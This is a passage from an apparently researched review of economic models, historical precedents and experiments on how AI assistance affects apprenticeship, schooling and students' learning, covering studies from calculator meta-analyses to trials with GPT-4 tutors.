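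The table continues the simplified calculation with a discount rate of 10 per cent and invented outputs per year.

| AI alone | Trained worker | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – | 10 | 368 |
| 40 | 150 | 3.75 | 10 | 552 |
| 60 | 100 | 1.67 | 5.1 | 306 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |

If recruiting and settling in a novice costs the firm 200, training no longer pays in the last row. Garicano (2025) likewise warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk is greatest where such costs are high.

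Firms may still train novices when the ratio is below e, however. If AI produced 60 alone and a trained worker produced 120, the ratio would be 2, but a novice would be worth 416 to the firm, more than before AI. The serious loss comes when firms stop taking novices at all, whereas shorter training can be a gain because the original bargain kept novices in training for inefficiently long.

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that universities could prepare graduates to produce more, from their first day at work, than AI does alone. Whether firms train graduates would then depend on what they had already learned as students. If students delegate to AI the practice that would have taken them past its level, fewer firms will find it worthwhile to train them.

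### Learning from weaker mentors

Even if firms keep every entry-level job, beginners may learn from worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working beside an expert because it cannot be fully written down. Each expert's project needs N units of routine work. Machines do M of them and novices do the rest, one unit each, so an expert who produces anything takes on N − M novices. Each novice later becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked with.

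There are as many novices as experts, and each working expert takes more than one, so only the better experts train anybody. Their methods spread and the economy grows. In the long run, output multiplies each generation by:

(N − M)^θ

θ is larger when outstanding experts are more common. In one of Ide's examples, N is 2.7, M is 1 and θ is 0.5. The best 59 per cent of experts then train 1.7 novices each, and output grows by 30 per cent per generation.

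Suppose AI takes over another 0.2 units of the routine work. Each expert now needs only 1.5 novices, and the rest go to weaker experts, who could not afford to hire before. The best 67 per cent of experts now train someone. Every novice still has a job and output rises at first, but growth falls to 22 per cent per generation because the best methods spread more slowly.

Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money and a wage cannot fall below zero. These experts therefore replace novices with machines without considering the future income that novices lose by missing better training. Ide shows that the loss from slower growth can outweigh the immediate gain in output.

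AI could also have the opposite effect by letting experts run more projects. If each expert in the example ran 1.2 projects instead of one, each would take on 1.8 novices, more than before AI, and growth would rise. Ide thinks early evidence fits displacement better, but that evidence does not yet show where the displaced juniors went. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether AI has reduced junior hiring at all. Even if the number of jobs were stable, that would not answer Ide's question.

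The model depends on people learning tacit knowledge mainly from mentors. In support, Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who found that younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. But AI may pass on some of this knowledge itself. Garicano attributes the gains of inexperienced customer-support agents to AI spreading the best agents' practices to everyone. If AI can do the same for harder skills, novices will lose less by working for a weaker expert.

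### Teaching the skills that AI makes cheap

Schools can add to the problem even when AI helps students learn. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that divides students' time between two skills. AI makes one of them easier to teach but later lowers its wage. Peterson's main example is coding, since AI can both tutor beginners and do routine programming.

Suppose that a school has ten hours to divide between coding and negotiation, that skill grows with the square root of the time spent, and that both skills pay the same today. The school gives each five hours. AI tutoring then raises the coding skill gained from any amount of time by 20 per cent, while AI at work will cut the coding wage by 30 per cent. A school that goes by today's wages raises coding to 5.9 hours, whereas one that foresaw the wage cut would lower it to 4.1. Peterson proves that the gap between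 these two choices widens as AI spreads.

The proof assumes that the fall in the wage outweighs the improvement in teaching. If the coding wage fell by only 10 per cent, the better-informed school would also increase its time on coding, to 5.4 hours, but would still spend less than the other school. The mistake would be in the same direction but much smaller.

The model also requires that the skills AI teaches well are the ones it replaces. Peterson tested this with a pilot survey in which 20 educators rated how much AI would help them teach various skills. A language model separately ranked the skills by how replaceable they were. The correlation between the two rankings across 90 skills was 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Since both rankings reflect expectations, the result supports the assumption only weakly.

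Peterson adds skills such as persistence, which schools rarely measure and which students may build by struggling with hard problems. If they do, a school that uses AI to remove the struggle would lose some of this benefit even if it forecast wages perfectly. The model predicts higher test scores in coding, so finding them would not count against it.

The wage may also be a poor guide to what schools should teach. If people need to know how to code to catch dangerous errors in AI's code, coding could be worth more to society than programmers earn from it. In that case, the school that spent 5.9 hours on coding might have made a good choice, though not for that reason.

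### What would count against each model

| Model | What it assumes about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Advises on individual cases and adds little to general knowledge | People who rely on AI advice contribute as much new general knowledge as before |
| Garicano and Rayo | Does novices' work and may make experts more productive | Training stays as long as before in jobs where the ratio is well below e |
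| Ide | Replaces novices without letting experts run many more projects | The best experts train as many novices as before, or weaker mentors produce equally good experts |
| Peterson | Helps most in teaching the skills it replaces at work | Those skills keep their wages, or schools cut the time they spend on them |

Researchers could test Garicano and Rayo's prediction fairly directly by comparing, for each occupation, what trained workers produce with AI and what AI produces alone. Testing Ide's model would require following individual juniors from one mentor to the next. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), most of the senior software engineers interviewed described using AI for work that juniors once learned from, but interviews do not show how skilled today's juniors will become.

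All four models also assume that skilled people remain productive. If AI could do everything an expert does just as well, the leverage ratio would fall to 1 and firms would stop training, but they would lose little output. The main remaining problem would be the one Garicano warns of, a shortage of people able to evaluate and override AI. The four models value skill by what it helps people produce or decide, so none measures how much that shortage would harm the people affected by AI's mistakes.

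## How students respond to cheap answers and to changing rewards for skill

Students could get easy answers long before AI. They have always been able to copy from classmates, pocket calculators entered schools in the 1970s, and the internet later supplied many more solutions. The rewards for skill have also changed, as factories, building booms and industrial robots altered what young people could earn with and without schooling. Economic models of AI and learning assume that students practise less when answers become easier to get, and that they learn less when the rewards for learning fall. These earlier episodes show how far students actually behave that way.

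### Calculators

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled the results of 79 studies of calculators in school mathematics and published the findings with Donald Dessart in 1986. Each study compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who covered the same material without them. In some of the studies, pupils took the final test without calculators, so the test measured unaided performance. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, repeated the analysis with 53 later studies and published a version of it in 2003. The table gives the results for tests without calculators.

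| Skill and pupils | Hembree (studies from 1969 to 1982) | Ellington (studies from 1984 to 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low ability | No change | Better |
| Computation, average ability, up to Grade 8 | Better, except worse in Grade 4 | No change |
| Computation, average ability, high school | Better | Better |
| Computation, high ability | No change | No change |
| Problem solving | Better for average ability, no change for others | Better in all grades |

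The only harm was in Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten. Many are still learning written multiplication and division then, so the calculator may have done the step they needed to practise. But the result may also be due to chance, because Hembree compared many grades and ability levels, and Ellington found no such harm in the later studies.

These findings apply to calculators that pupils used alongside traditional lessons, in which they still learned written methods. They also provide little evidence about lasting skill. Ellington found too few studies of retention to reach a significant result, and too few to analyse whether pupils could apply what they had learned to new problems. If calculators weakened skills only months later, most of these studies would have missed it.

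### From one step to the whole problem

Suppose three notebooks cost $4.50 and a pupil has to find the price of 14. A pupil with a calculator must still realise that they need the price of one notebook first, then divide and multiply to get $21. A pupil who multiplies $4.50 by 14 gets $63 and has to notice that this is too much. The calculator does the arithmetic, but the pupil still has to set up the problem and judge the answer.

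AI can do all three, because students can paste in the whole question. Graphing problems are harder to delegate, as a student has to upload a screenshot and then redraw the graph in the homework software. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that since ChatGPT's release, students on one mathematics platform have hurried through word problems but not graphing problems.

Calculators and AI affect a student's incentives differently. Suppose an assignment takes 10 units of effort and the grade is worth 8 to the student. If a calculator saves 3 units, the student will put in the remaining 7 to get the grade, even if they place no value on the skill itself, and will practise setting up problems along the way. If AI can earn the grade with no effort from the student, they get that practice only if they choose it for its own sake.

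A student can also use AI like a calculator, by asking it only for the arithmetic, but has to set that limit because AI can do more than a simple calculator. Students need no encouragement to use AI. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, contrasts AI with online mathematics programs, which by one account benefit mainly the 5 per cent of students who use them as intended.

### Copied homework

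Copying homework is a closer precedent for using AI than using a calculator is, since copying gives the student a finished answer. Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, looked for copying in the records of an online physics tutor at MIT. They counted a problem as copied if a student entered all the correct answers in less time than an average student would need to read the question and type them. By this measure, students copied about 11 per cent of problems. Most students copied less than 10 per cent of their problems, but some, the "repetitive copiers", copied more than 30 per cent.

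Students who copied problems with algebraic answers fell two standard deviations behind on similar exam problems over the semester, enough to move an average student to about the bottom 2 per cent of the class. Repetitive copiers failed the course about three times as often as other students. According to MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, the two groups had started the semester with equal ability in mathematics and physics. However, copying had no significant link with how much students' understanding of concepts improved.

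Repetitive copiers may also have studied less in other ways, so copying may not have caused the whole decline. Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, argued that it did cause the decline on algebraic problems, because copiers still learned the topics on which they did their own homework. Students neglecting the whole course would have done badly on those topics too. The result for concepts fits Lee's argument, since copying a formula skips practice in algebra. But copying may also have had little effect on concepts because students learned them mainly in class.

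The timing of the copying suggests that weak self-control played a part. Two nights before the weekly deadline, students who copied little or nothing had finished about half of the assignment, while repetitive copiers had finished about 15 per cent. Copying increased as the deadline approached, and was three times as common after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks. Palazzo and colleagues concluded that the immediate cause was time pressure on students who started late. Present bias predicts this pattern. But students who mainly wanted a grade also copied more than those who mainly wanted an education, so some copiers may have placed little value on the skill.

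Changes to the courses greatly reduced copying, which fell from about 11 per cent of problems to less than 3 per cent over three years. The largest drop came when MIT replaced lectures in mechanics with smaller interactive classes. Copying halved again in the electricity course after the department changed the software to make copying harder and replaced pass/no-record grading with letter grades. Fewer students failed as well, but students also had more contact with teachers, so the drop in failures does not show how much harm copying had done.

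In an anonymous survey, the MIT students admitted to about a third less copying than the researchers had detected. Students may understate their use of AI too.

Glass and Kang (2020) followed 2,433 students in lecture courses at Rutgers University over eleven years, as answers became easier to look up. After each lecture, students took a short online quiz at home, and exams later tested the same facts. The share of students who did better on the quizzes than on the exams rose from 14 per cent in 2008 to 55 per cent in 2017. In the last two years of the study, students reported how they did the quizzes. Only those who worked out their own answers, rather than copying them from another source, benefited from them. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, reviewed the study and put the share of students who looked up answers in 2017 at nearly 60 per cent.

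The rise from 14 to 55 per cent shows that homework scores became a worse guide to what students knew, but it does not prove that students learned less. Suppose a student who scores 70 per cent on homework quizzes and 75 per cent on exams starts to look up the quiz answers and then scores 95 per cent on the quizzes. This student would be among the 55 per cent even if their exam score stayed at 75.

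There is also some evidence of a loss in learning. According to Rutgers' *relying on the internet for homework is hurting long-term retention*, students who did better on homework than on exams scored half to a full letter grade lower on exams. But weaker students may be more likely to look answers up. Glass and Kang blamed smartphones, but the Fordham Institute objects that their survey did not ask whether students had used the internet or the textbook. The courses also changed in 2012, from learning and memory to human cognition.

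Glass recommends that students commit to their own answer before looking up the correct one. That way they would still practise recalling the material, which helped the self-testers in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. Students could use AI the same way, but they would have to resist asking it first.

### Factory jobs, house building and robots

Students who copy learn less from their courses, and when wages change, young people may leave education altogether. Atkin (2016) estimated how new export factories affected schooling in Mexico by comparing areas where they opened at different times between 1986 and 2000. For every 25 factory jobs created, one student left school at Grade 9 instead of continuing to Grade 12. The effect came from jobs that required little skill, because these raised the pay that a student gave up by staying in school.

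In an early draft of the study, *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico* (2010), Atkin also estimated that by 2000, the students who had left school for factory jobs earned less than they would have if the jobs had never come and they had stayed in school longer. These students may have underinvested in school by their own standard. But a teenager from a poor family may have good reason to prefer money now to more money later, and may not be able to borrow against future earnings.

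The economists Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo found a similar response to the American housing boom of the 2000s. In cities with larger booms, young people had better job prospects and fewer went to college, especially two-year colleges. The gains in jobs and pay largely disappeared in the bust, but people who were college age during the boom remained less educated. So a temporary change in rewards can have a lasting effect on skill.

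Robots had the opposite effect on schooling. In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) compared local labour markets in the United States between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that each additional robot led four people to enrol in college. The increase came through community colleges, and graduates shifted towards applied fields such as computer science and engineering. They attribute the increase to people giving up less pay to go to college once robots had worsened their other options. In an LSE blog post, they add that new technology also creates jobs that displaced workers lack the skills to do, which gives people another reason to study.

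AI could raise or lower enrolment, depending on whose work it replaces. Suppose graduates earn $50,000 a year and other workers earn $30,000. If robots cut the other workers' pay to $25,000, a degree brings an extra $25,000 a year instead of $20,000, and each year of study costs $5,000 less in lost pay. If AI instead cuts graduates' pay to $45,000, a degree brings only an extra $15,000 a year, and studying costs as much as before.

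Enrolment is also becoming a worse measure of skill. Students who go to college because AI has taken the job they would otherwise have had can also have AI do their coursework. More young people could then earn degrees while each learned less.

### Choosing an occupation after ChatGPT

Some young people changed their career plans soon after the release of ChatGPT. In Switzerland, most teenagers start a three- or four-year apprenticeship after compulsory school, choosing from about 240 occupations. Many were making this choice when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) examined searches on the national website for apprenticeship vacancies from January 2021 to June 2023. Adjusted for the time of year, holidays and the popularity of each occupation, searches fell by about 8 per cent after the launch. The number of vacancies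 did not change significantly, so a lack of openings does not explain the fall.

Searches fell by about 14 per cent for occupations that mainly involve cognitive tasks and by about 5 per cent for manual ones. The drop was largest for routine cognitive occupations, at about 18 per cent, and smallest for routine manual ones, at about 3 per cent. Before ChatGPT, experts had expected automation to replace mainly routine and manual work. The teenagers' choices were closer to experts' later ratings of AI exposure.

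The 8 per cent figure is less certain than it may seem from the study's 4.6 million observations. Because the estimate allows for general differences between years, and all the 2023 data come from after the launch, it depends mainly on whether searches in December 2022 were lower than usual for that time of year. But the published version, *This time it's different* (2025), used several other methods and also found a decline in the short and medium term.

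The number of apprenticeship contracts did not fall, but Goller and colleagues found signs that the quality of applicants did. The decline was clearest for commercial employees, the most widely offered apprenticeship in Switzerland. Some of the stronger applicants may have gone elsewhere, and they may have lost nothing if they chose other demanding work. But commercial firms may later have fewer able people to check AI's work, and a teenager choosing a different career has no reason to consider that.

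A fall in enrolment in computing degrees would be just as hard to interpret. Some students may respond as Becker's theory predicts and avoid computer science because they expect programming to pay less. Others may enrol but have AI write their programs. Enrolment figures would not distinguish this second group from other enrolled students, even though they might graduate with little skill.

### What adolescents expect from work with AI

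The Swiss teenagers may have avoided some occupations because they feared that AI would replace them, or because they did not want to work with AI. To separate these reasons, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, surveyed 7,285 Swiss adolescents, most of them about 15 years old. Each respondent made three choices, each between two imaginary training programmes. The programmes led to jobs that differed in salary, the share of tasks done with AI, whether employers encouraged further training, and the risk that technology would replace the whole occupation within five years.

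Respondents wanted an extra 853 Swiss francs a month, about 12 per cent of a typical salary, to accept a 20-percentage-point increase in their risk of being replaced. They wanted only 113 francs more to do an additional 20 per cent of their tasks with AI. Girls wanted 187 francs for this and boys 49, and differences in grades and preferred type of work did not explain the gap.

Respondents disliked working with AI mainly when it came with a greater risk of replacement. If the risk stayed the same, they were willing to give up 101 francs a month for more AI use. If the risk rose, they wanted 117 francs for the extra AI use, on top of what they wanted for the risk itself. They also disliked further increases in AI use once AI was involved in a large share of the work. Fear of replacement therefore probably explains more of the fall in apprenticeship searches than dislike of AI does.

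The adolescents also valued learning. They were willing to accept 639 francs less a month, about 9 per cent of a typical salary, for a job with further training, and were more willing to work with AI in such jobs. But the training was years away and required no immediate effort. Present-biased students would make the same choice, and might still delegate tonight's homework to AI.

The choices show how much a given risk matters to adolescents. Because Gschwendt and colleagues set the salaries and the risks, the choices do not show what adolescents expect to earn or how large they think the risk is for a particular occupation. A teenager who greatly overestimates the risk to office work could avoid a worthwhile apprenticeship even without a self-control problem.

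In a RAND survey that FutureEd describes, students said they worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, while more of them admitted to using it for schoolwork. Students who worry about AI and use it anyway may lack self-control, may have decided that the time saved is worth the loss, or may fear falling behind classmates who use it.

### Wanting limits on one's own use

A student's wish to restrict their own access to AI is better evidence of a self-control problem than a test score, because a student who finds it easy to decline AI has no need for a block. In the worked example of Fudenberg and Levine's model, a student with a self-control problem and one who is impatient but not tempted both delegate and stay unskilled when AI is available, so a test score would not distinguish them. However, the student with a self-control problem would give up nearly 2 per cent of their average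 value to have AI blocked, while the other would refuse a free block.

Some students try to limit their use of AI, including seven of those interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* The computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* resolved to do this but broke their resolutions near deadlines, much as MIT students who started late turned to copying.

Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student who researches AI and learning, described a similar decision to the reporter Jill Barshay in a Hechinger Report column that FutureEd republished. After several months of using ChatGPT to polish the English in research papers, Rismanchian noticed a loss of writing ability and stopped using AI to write, but kept using it to code. Rismanchian may have been responding to new information about the harm, not struggling with temptation. The computing students who broke their own resolutions are stronger evidence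 of a self-control problem, though they may just have been short of time.

Researchers could test this more directly by letting students block AI on their own devices before an assignment begins, with no way to undo the block until the deadline. They could measure how many students choose the block when it is free and how many still choose it for a small fee. If many students paid, their choice would be hard to explain without temptation. If few did, the result would be less informative, because some students may wrongly expect to resist AI or believe they learn just as much with it.

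The offer would have to cover only the student's own access. Students who compete for grades may want a ban for everyone, even if they have no trouble controlling their own use, because they use AI mainly to keep up with classmates.

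## Short experiments: practising with AI, then working without it

Students choose whether to copy homework, so the records from MIT and Rutgers could not show whether copying caused low exam marks. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to practise with or without AI. Everyone then takes the same test without AI. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a clear difference in test scores must come from how they practised.

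Practising with AI lowered later scores in experiments on mathematics and reading, but raised them in experiments on studying a new topic and writing letters.

### A chatbot and a guarded tutor

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

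The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the full solution.

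| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or 5.4 points (the margin of error runs from about 1 to 10 points). Students using GPT Tutor scored 64.5 in practice, more than double the 28.4 scored by students with a textbook, but the tutor had almost no effect on exam scores. Its safeguards prevented most of the harm, but students learned no more with it than with a textbook.

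Most students used GPT Base to get answers, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 per cent of the time, used a wrong method in 42 per cent of its answers and made an arithmetic slip in 8 per cent. Students' exam losses were not clearly larger on the problems where the chatbot tended to use a wrong method, so learning wrong methods from it does not clearly explain those losses. Arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although students knew enough arithmetic to catch them. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were copying answers without following the solutions.

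The chatbot's errors may still explain part of the loss. By the same analysis, students would have lost about 3.5 points on exam problems if the chatbot had always been right, compared with 5.5 points at its actual error rates. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 3.5-point loss could be due to chance. Today's AI would solve nearly all of these problems, which would remove the harm from errors but make copying more rewarding.

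Students had their notes beside them and a grade at stake, yet they handed in work with arithmetic errors that many of them could have corrected. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether these students failed to see the errors or did not bother to look. The difference matters for oversight because more practice in mathematics would help only students who looked but failed to see the errors.

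The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT Tutor prevented the loss by being accurate, since it had the right solutions, or by not giving students the answers. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning to write proofs, proposes a trial that would separate these effects. One group would use a chat that gives answers, another would use a chat that gives only hints, and a third would get feedback on their own attempts. All three would use the same underlying model.

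### Giving up after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three much shorter experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment followed the same plan with reading comprehension questions, five with AI and three without.

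People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

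The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by asking it for answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26 per cent of the people without AI and only 3 per cent of those with it, so more weak performers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with an unaided test at the start. This removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment found larger effects on both measures, but had far fewer participants.

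Skipped problems counted as wrong answers, so some of the gap reflects giving up rather than a lack of skill. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83 per cent. This comparison is rough because people with weaker skills may skip more problems.

These adults had learned fractions years before, so ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have erased that knowledge. But the people without AI had just warmed up on a dozen similar problems, which may have helped them. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation: people get used to how fast AI finishes a task and then find unaided work more tiring. If this is right, working without AI takes more self-control after using it. The experiments do not test that explanation. Participants also did the final problems immediately after losing the AI,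 so the effect might fade within an hour. People may also try harder in an exam that counts than in a survey that pays the same if they skip a problem.

### Studying and writing with AI

In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students at Middlebury, a selective American college, learned about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. The students without AI answered 56.3 per cent of the test questions correctly, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the gap was 3.9 points.

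The lasting gain is less certain than it first appeared. In the July 2026 version of the study, the gain was 0.27 SD on both tests. A revision in October lowered the later gain to 0.21 SD, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time even if AI had no effect. The immediate gain is also uncertain, because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during that test. Excluding those who admitted it lowers the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. Students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it that week, by 0.24 SD, which supports the view that they had learned more.

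*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects. In this study, 2,238 adults received a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as "less is more". One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter alone, another practised with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. The people who had practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.38 SD better than those of people who had practised alone, and they were still 0.41 SD ahead a day later. They had also worked less, typing about a quarter as much.

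The size of this gain depends on how one judges a letter. Lira and colleagues used an AI model to score how well each letter followed the five principles, the same ones the AI tool applied. Human readers choosing between pairs of letters preferred those by people who had practised with AI 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those who had practised alone. So the training may have improved people's use of the principles more than their chances of an interview.

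In another experiment, with 2,997 people, Lira and colleagues compared the AI tool with feedback from professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience. The people who had used AI then followed the principles better than those who had worked with an editor, by 0.20 SD, although human readers rated the two groups' letters equally. People who had used AI did better on both measures than those who had searched Google for examples and tips.

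### What the AI replaced

The table puts the results on a common scale. It leaves out the first experiment by Liu and colleagues because of its uneven exclusions.

| Study | What AI did during practice | What the test required | Effect of AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solved problems | Solving similar problems | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Solving similar problems | −0.01 |
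| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Solved problems | Solving similar problems | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answered questions | Answering similar questions | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explained, searched and drafted | Knowing facts and concepts | +0.28; +0.21 after a week |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewrote a letter | Rewriting another letter | +0.38; +0.41 after a day |

In the mathematics experiments, the AI did what people later had to do alone. The Middlebury students could mainly delegate drafting, but the test measured their knowledge of the topic. Students without AI spent 53 per cent of their time on writing. Those with access spent about 5 percentage points less, which gave them less writing practice but more time to read and search for material. Software developers also fit the pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that those who used AI to learn an unfamiliar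 programming library did worse on a later test without it.

The cover-letter experiment does not fit this pattern, because people improved even though the AI did the task they were later tested on, rewriting a letter. One reason for the gain is that the AI replaced practice that taught people almost nothing. Those who had practised alone did no better a day later than those who had not practised at all.

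The AI's letter was also a good example to learn from. In an experiment by Lira and colleagues with 2,003 people, some participants could only look at a letter the AI had rewritten, not edit it. They improved as much as people who had practised with the AI tool, and spent over two minutes less. A reader can see in a finished letter how the writer cut words and arranged the points, but learning that (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 equals 11/20 does not teach someone how to add thirds and quarters. For this reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming.

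The benefits of practising with AI might carry over to working without it if students study the steps. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and by about 2 per cent with no help. Worked solutions can therefore teach mathematics, but students who want only the answer can skip the steps, as many students with GPT Base seem to have done.

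The results also depend on the kind of test. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a study in construction engineering, learners recalled facts about equally well whether they had worked without AI, with AI, or with AI and guidance on how to prompt it. On open questions that required more thought, only the group with guidance did better. Contractor and Reyes used multiple-choice questions, which may miss some gains or losses in students' reasoning, though the essays a week later partly make up for this.

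The timing of the tests does not explain the disagreement, because the studies that found gains tested people again later. But it may hide some of the harm. Bastani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested people only straight after practice. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the benefit of effortful practice appeared only after a delay, so students who copied answers might have been further behind a week later. Or they might have caught up, if the immediate loss came mostly from tiredness or frustration.

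### Being given AI and choosing how to use it

The table compares everyone who was given AI, including those who never used it, with everyone who was not. About 30 per cent of the Middlebury students with access did not use the ChatGPT account the researchers provided. If access made no difference to those students, the others must have gained more than the average of 7.2 points. Contractor and Reyes, still relying on random assignment, estimate their gain at 10.4 points.

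Comparisons between kinds of users do not show the AI's effect, because people chose how to use it. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the people with AI said that they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Those who said they had not used the AI solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent in the group that never had access. Both of these last two groups had worked alone, so the AI cannot have caused the gap between them. With only 37 people, chance may explain some of it, but the more able or determined people probably also chose to ignore the AI. The three problems at the start, on which all the groups did about equally well, were too easy to reveal this. Similar differences between people may also explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who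 asked for answers.

The Middlebury evidence on different uses of AI is weaker still. A research assistant who classified the chats found only seven students who had AI write for them, the group that lost its advantage within a week. An AI model classifying the chats found 18. By either count, these students knew more about their topic at the start. They answered over 40 per cent of the first questions correctly, while those who used AI for explanations answered about 26 per cent correctly.

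Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning how people use AI, as well as whether they have it. Bastani and colleagues did this with GPT Tutor, and Lira and colleagues did it with the letter that people could only read. These comparisons are much better evidence that how people use AI matters than comparisons between groups that people sorted themselves into.

To choose a good way of using AI, students would also need to notice how it affects their learning, and most did not. Students with GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, but they had not. People who practised letters with AI learned more than those who practised alone, but reported learning about as much. The Middlebury students with AI rated their knowledge no higher than the others did, although their average guess at how much AI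 had changed their scores was close to the actual change.

Onlookers were no better at judging which kind of practice taught more. When Lira and colleagues described their experiment to 150 people, 65 per cent wrongly expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI. A student who shares that belief could avoid a useful tool.

### What happens over months

Each of these experiments fixed something that students normally decide for themselves. The Middlebury experiment fixed the time available. Both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, so AI increased learning per minute. The session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 SD, and AI added 0.28 SD. If learning were proportional to time, a student who used AI to finish about seven and a half minutes early would lose the whole advantage. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not claim that wider use of AI will raise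 learning overall.

A single session also cannot show how habits form. The reliance that Liu and colleagues describe would reinforce itself, because each quick answer would make the next unaided task feel harder. Huang and Vishnoi's model predicts a similar cycle, but through loss of skill. A drop in effort over three problems does not show that either cycle has begun, and people may recover as soon as they have to work alone for longer. The Turkish students used the same kind of chatbot in four sessions. As the sessions went on, those with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and more often tried to solve the problem themselves. Good habits may therefore form too, at least when the tool does not give answers.

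Gains may shrink with repetition too. A person may learn most of what they can from the first well-edited letter, then learn little more from having AI rewrite the next fifty, while losing practice in writing. Lira and colleagues gave people AI only once and say they do not know when further use stops helping. They point to the board game Go as a hopeful case, because human players have made better and more original moves since AI surpassed them. But those players still have to play their own games without AI.

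The trials also limited people's choice of tool. In Turkey, the laptops could open only the researchers' chatbot, and a teacher and an assistant watched for other programs. Students with GPT Tutor had to accept hints or work alone. At home, a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot instead, and the students most tempted to copy are probably the most likely to switch.

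## Trials in real courses, and what pooled studies show

Trials in real courses measure the effect of a school or university offering an AI tutor, regardless of whether or how students use it. The results range from a doubling of learning in a physics lesson to a sizeable fall in final grades.

### A tutor built for a physics lesson

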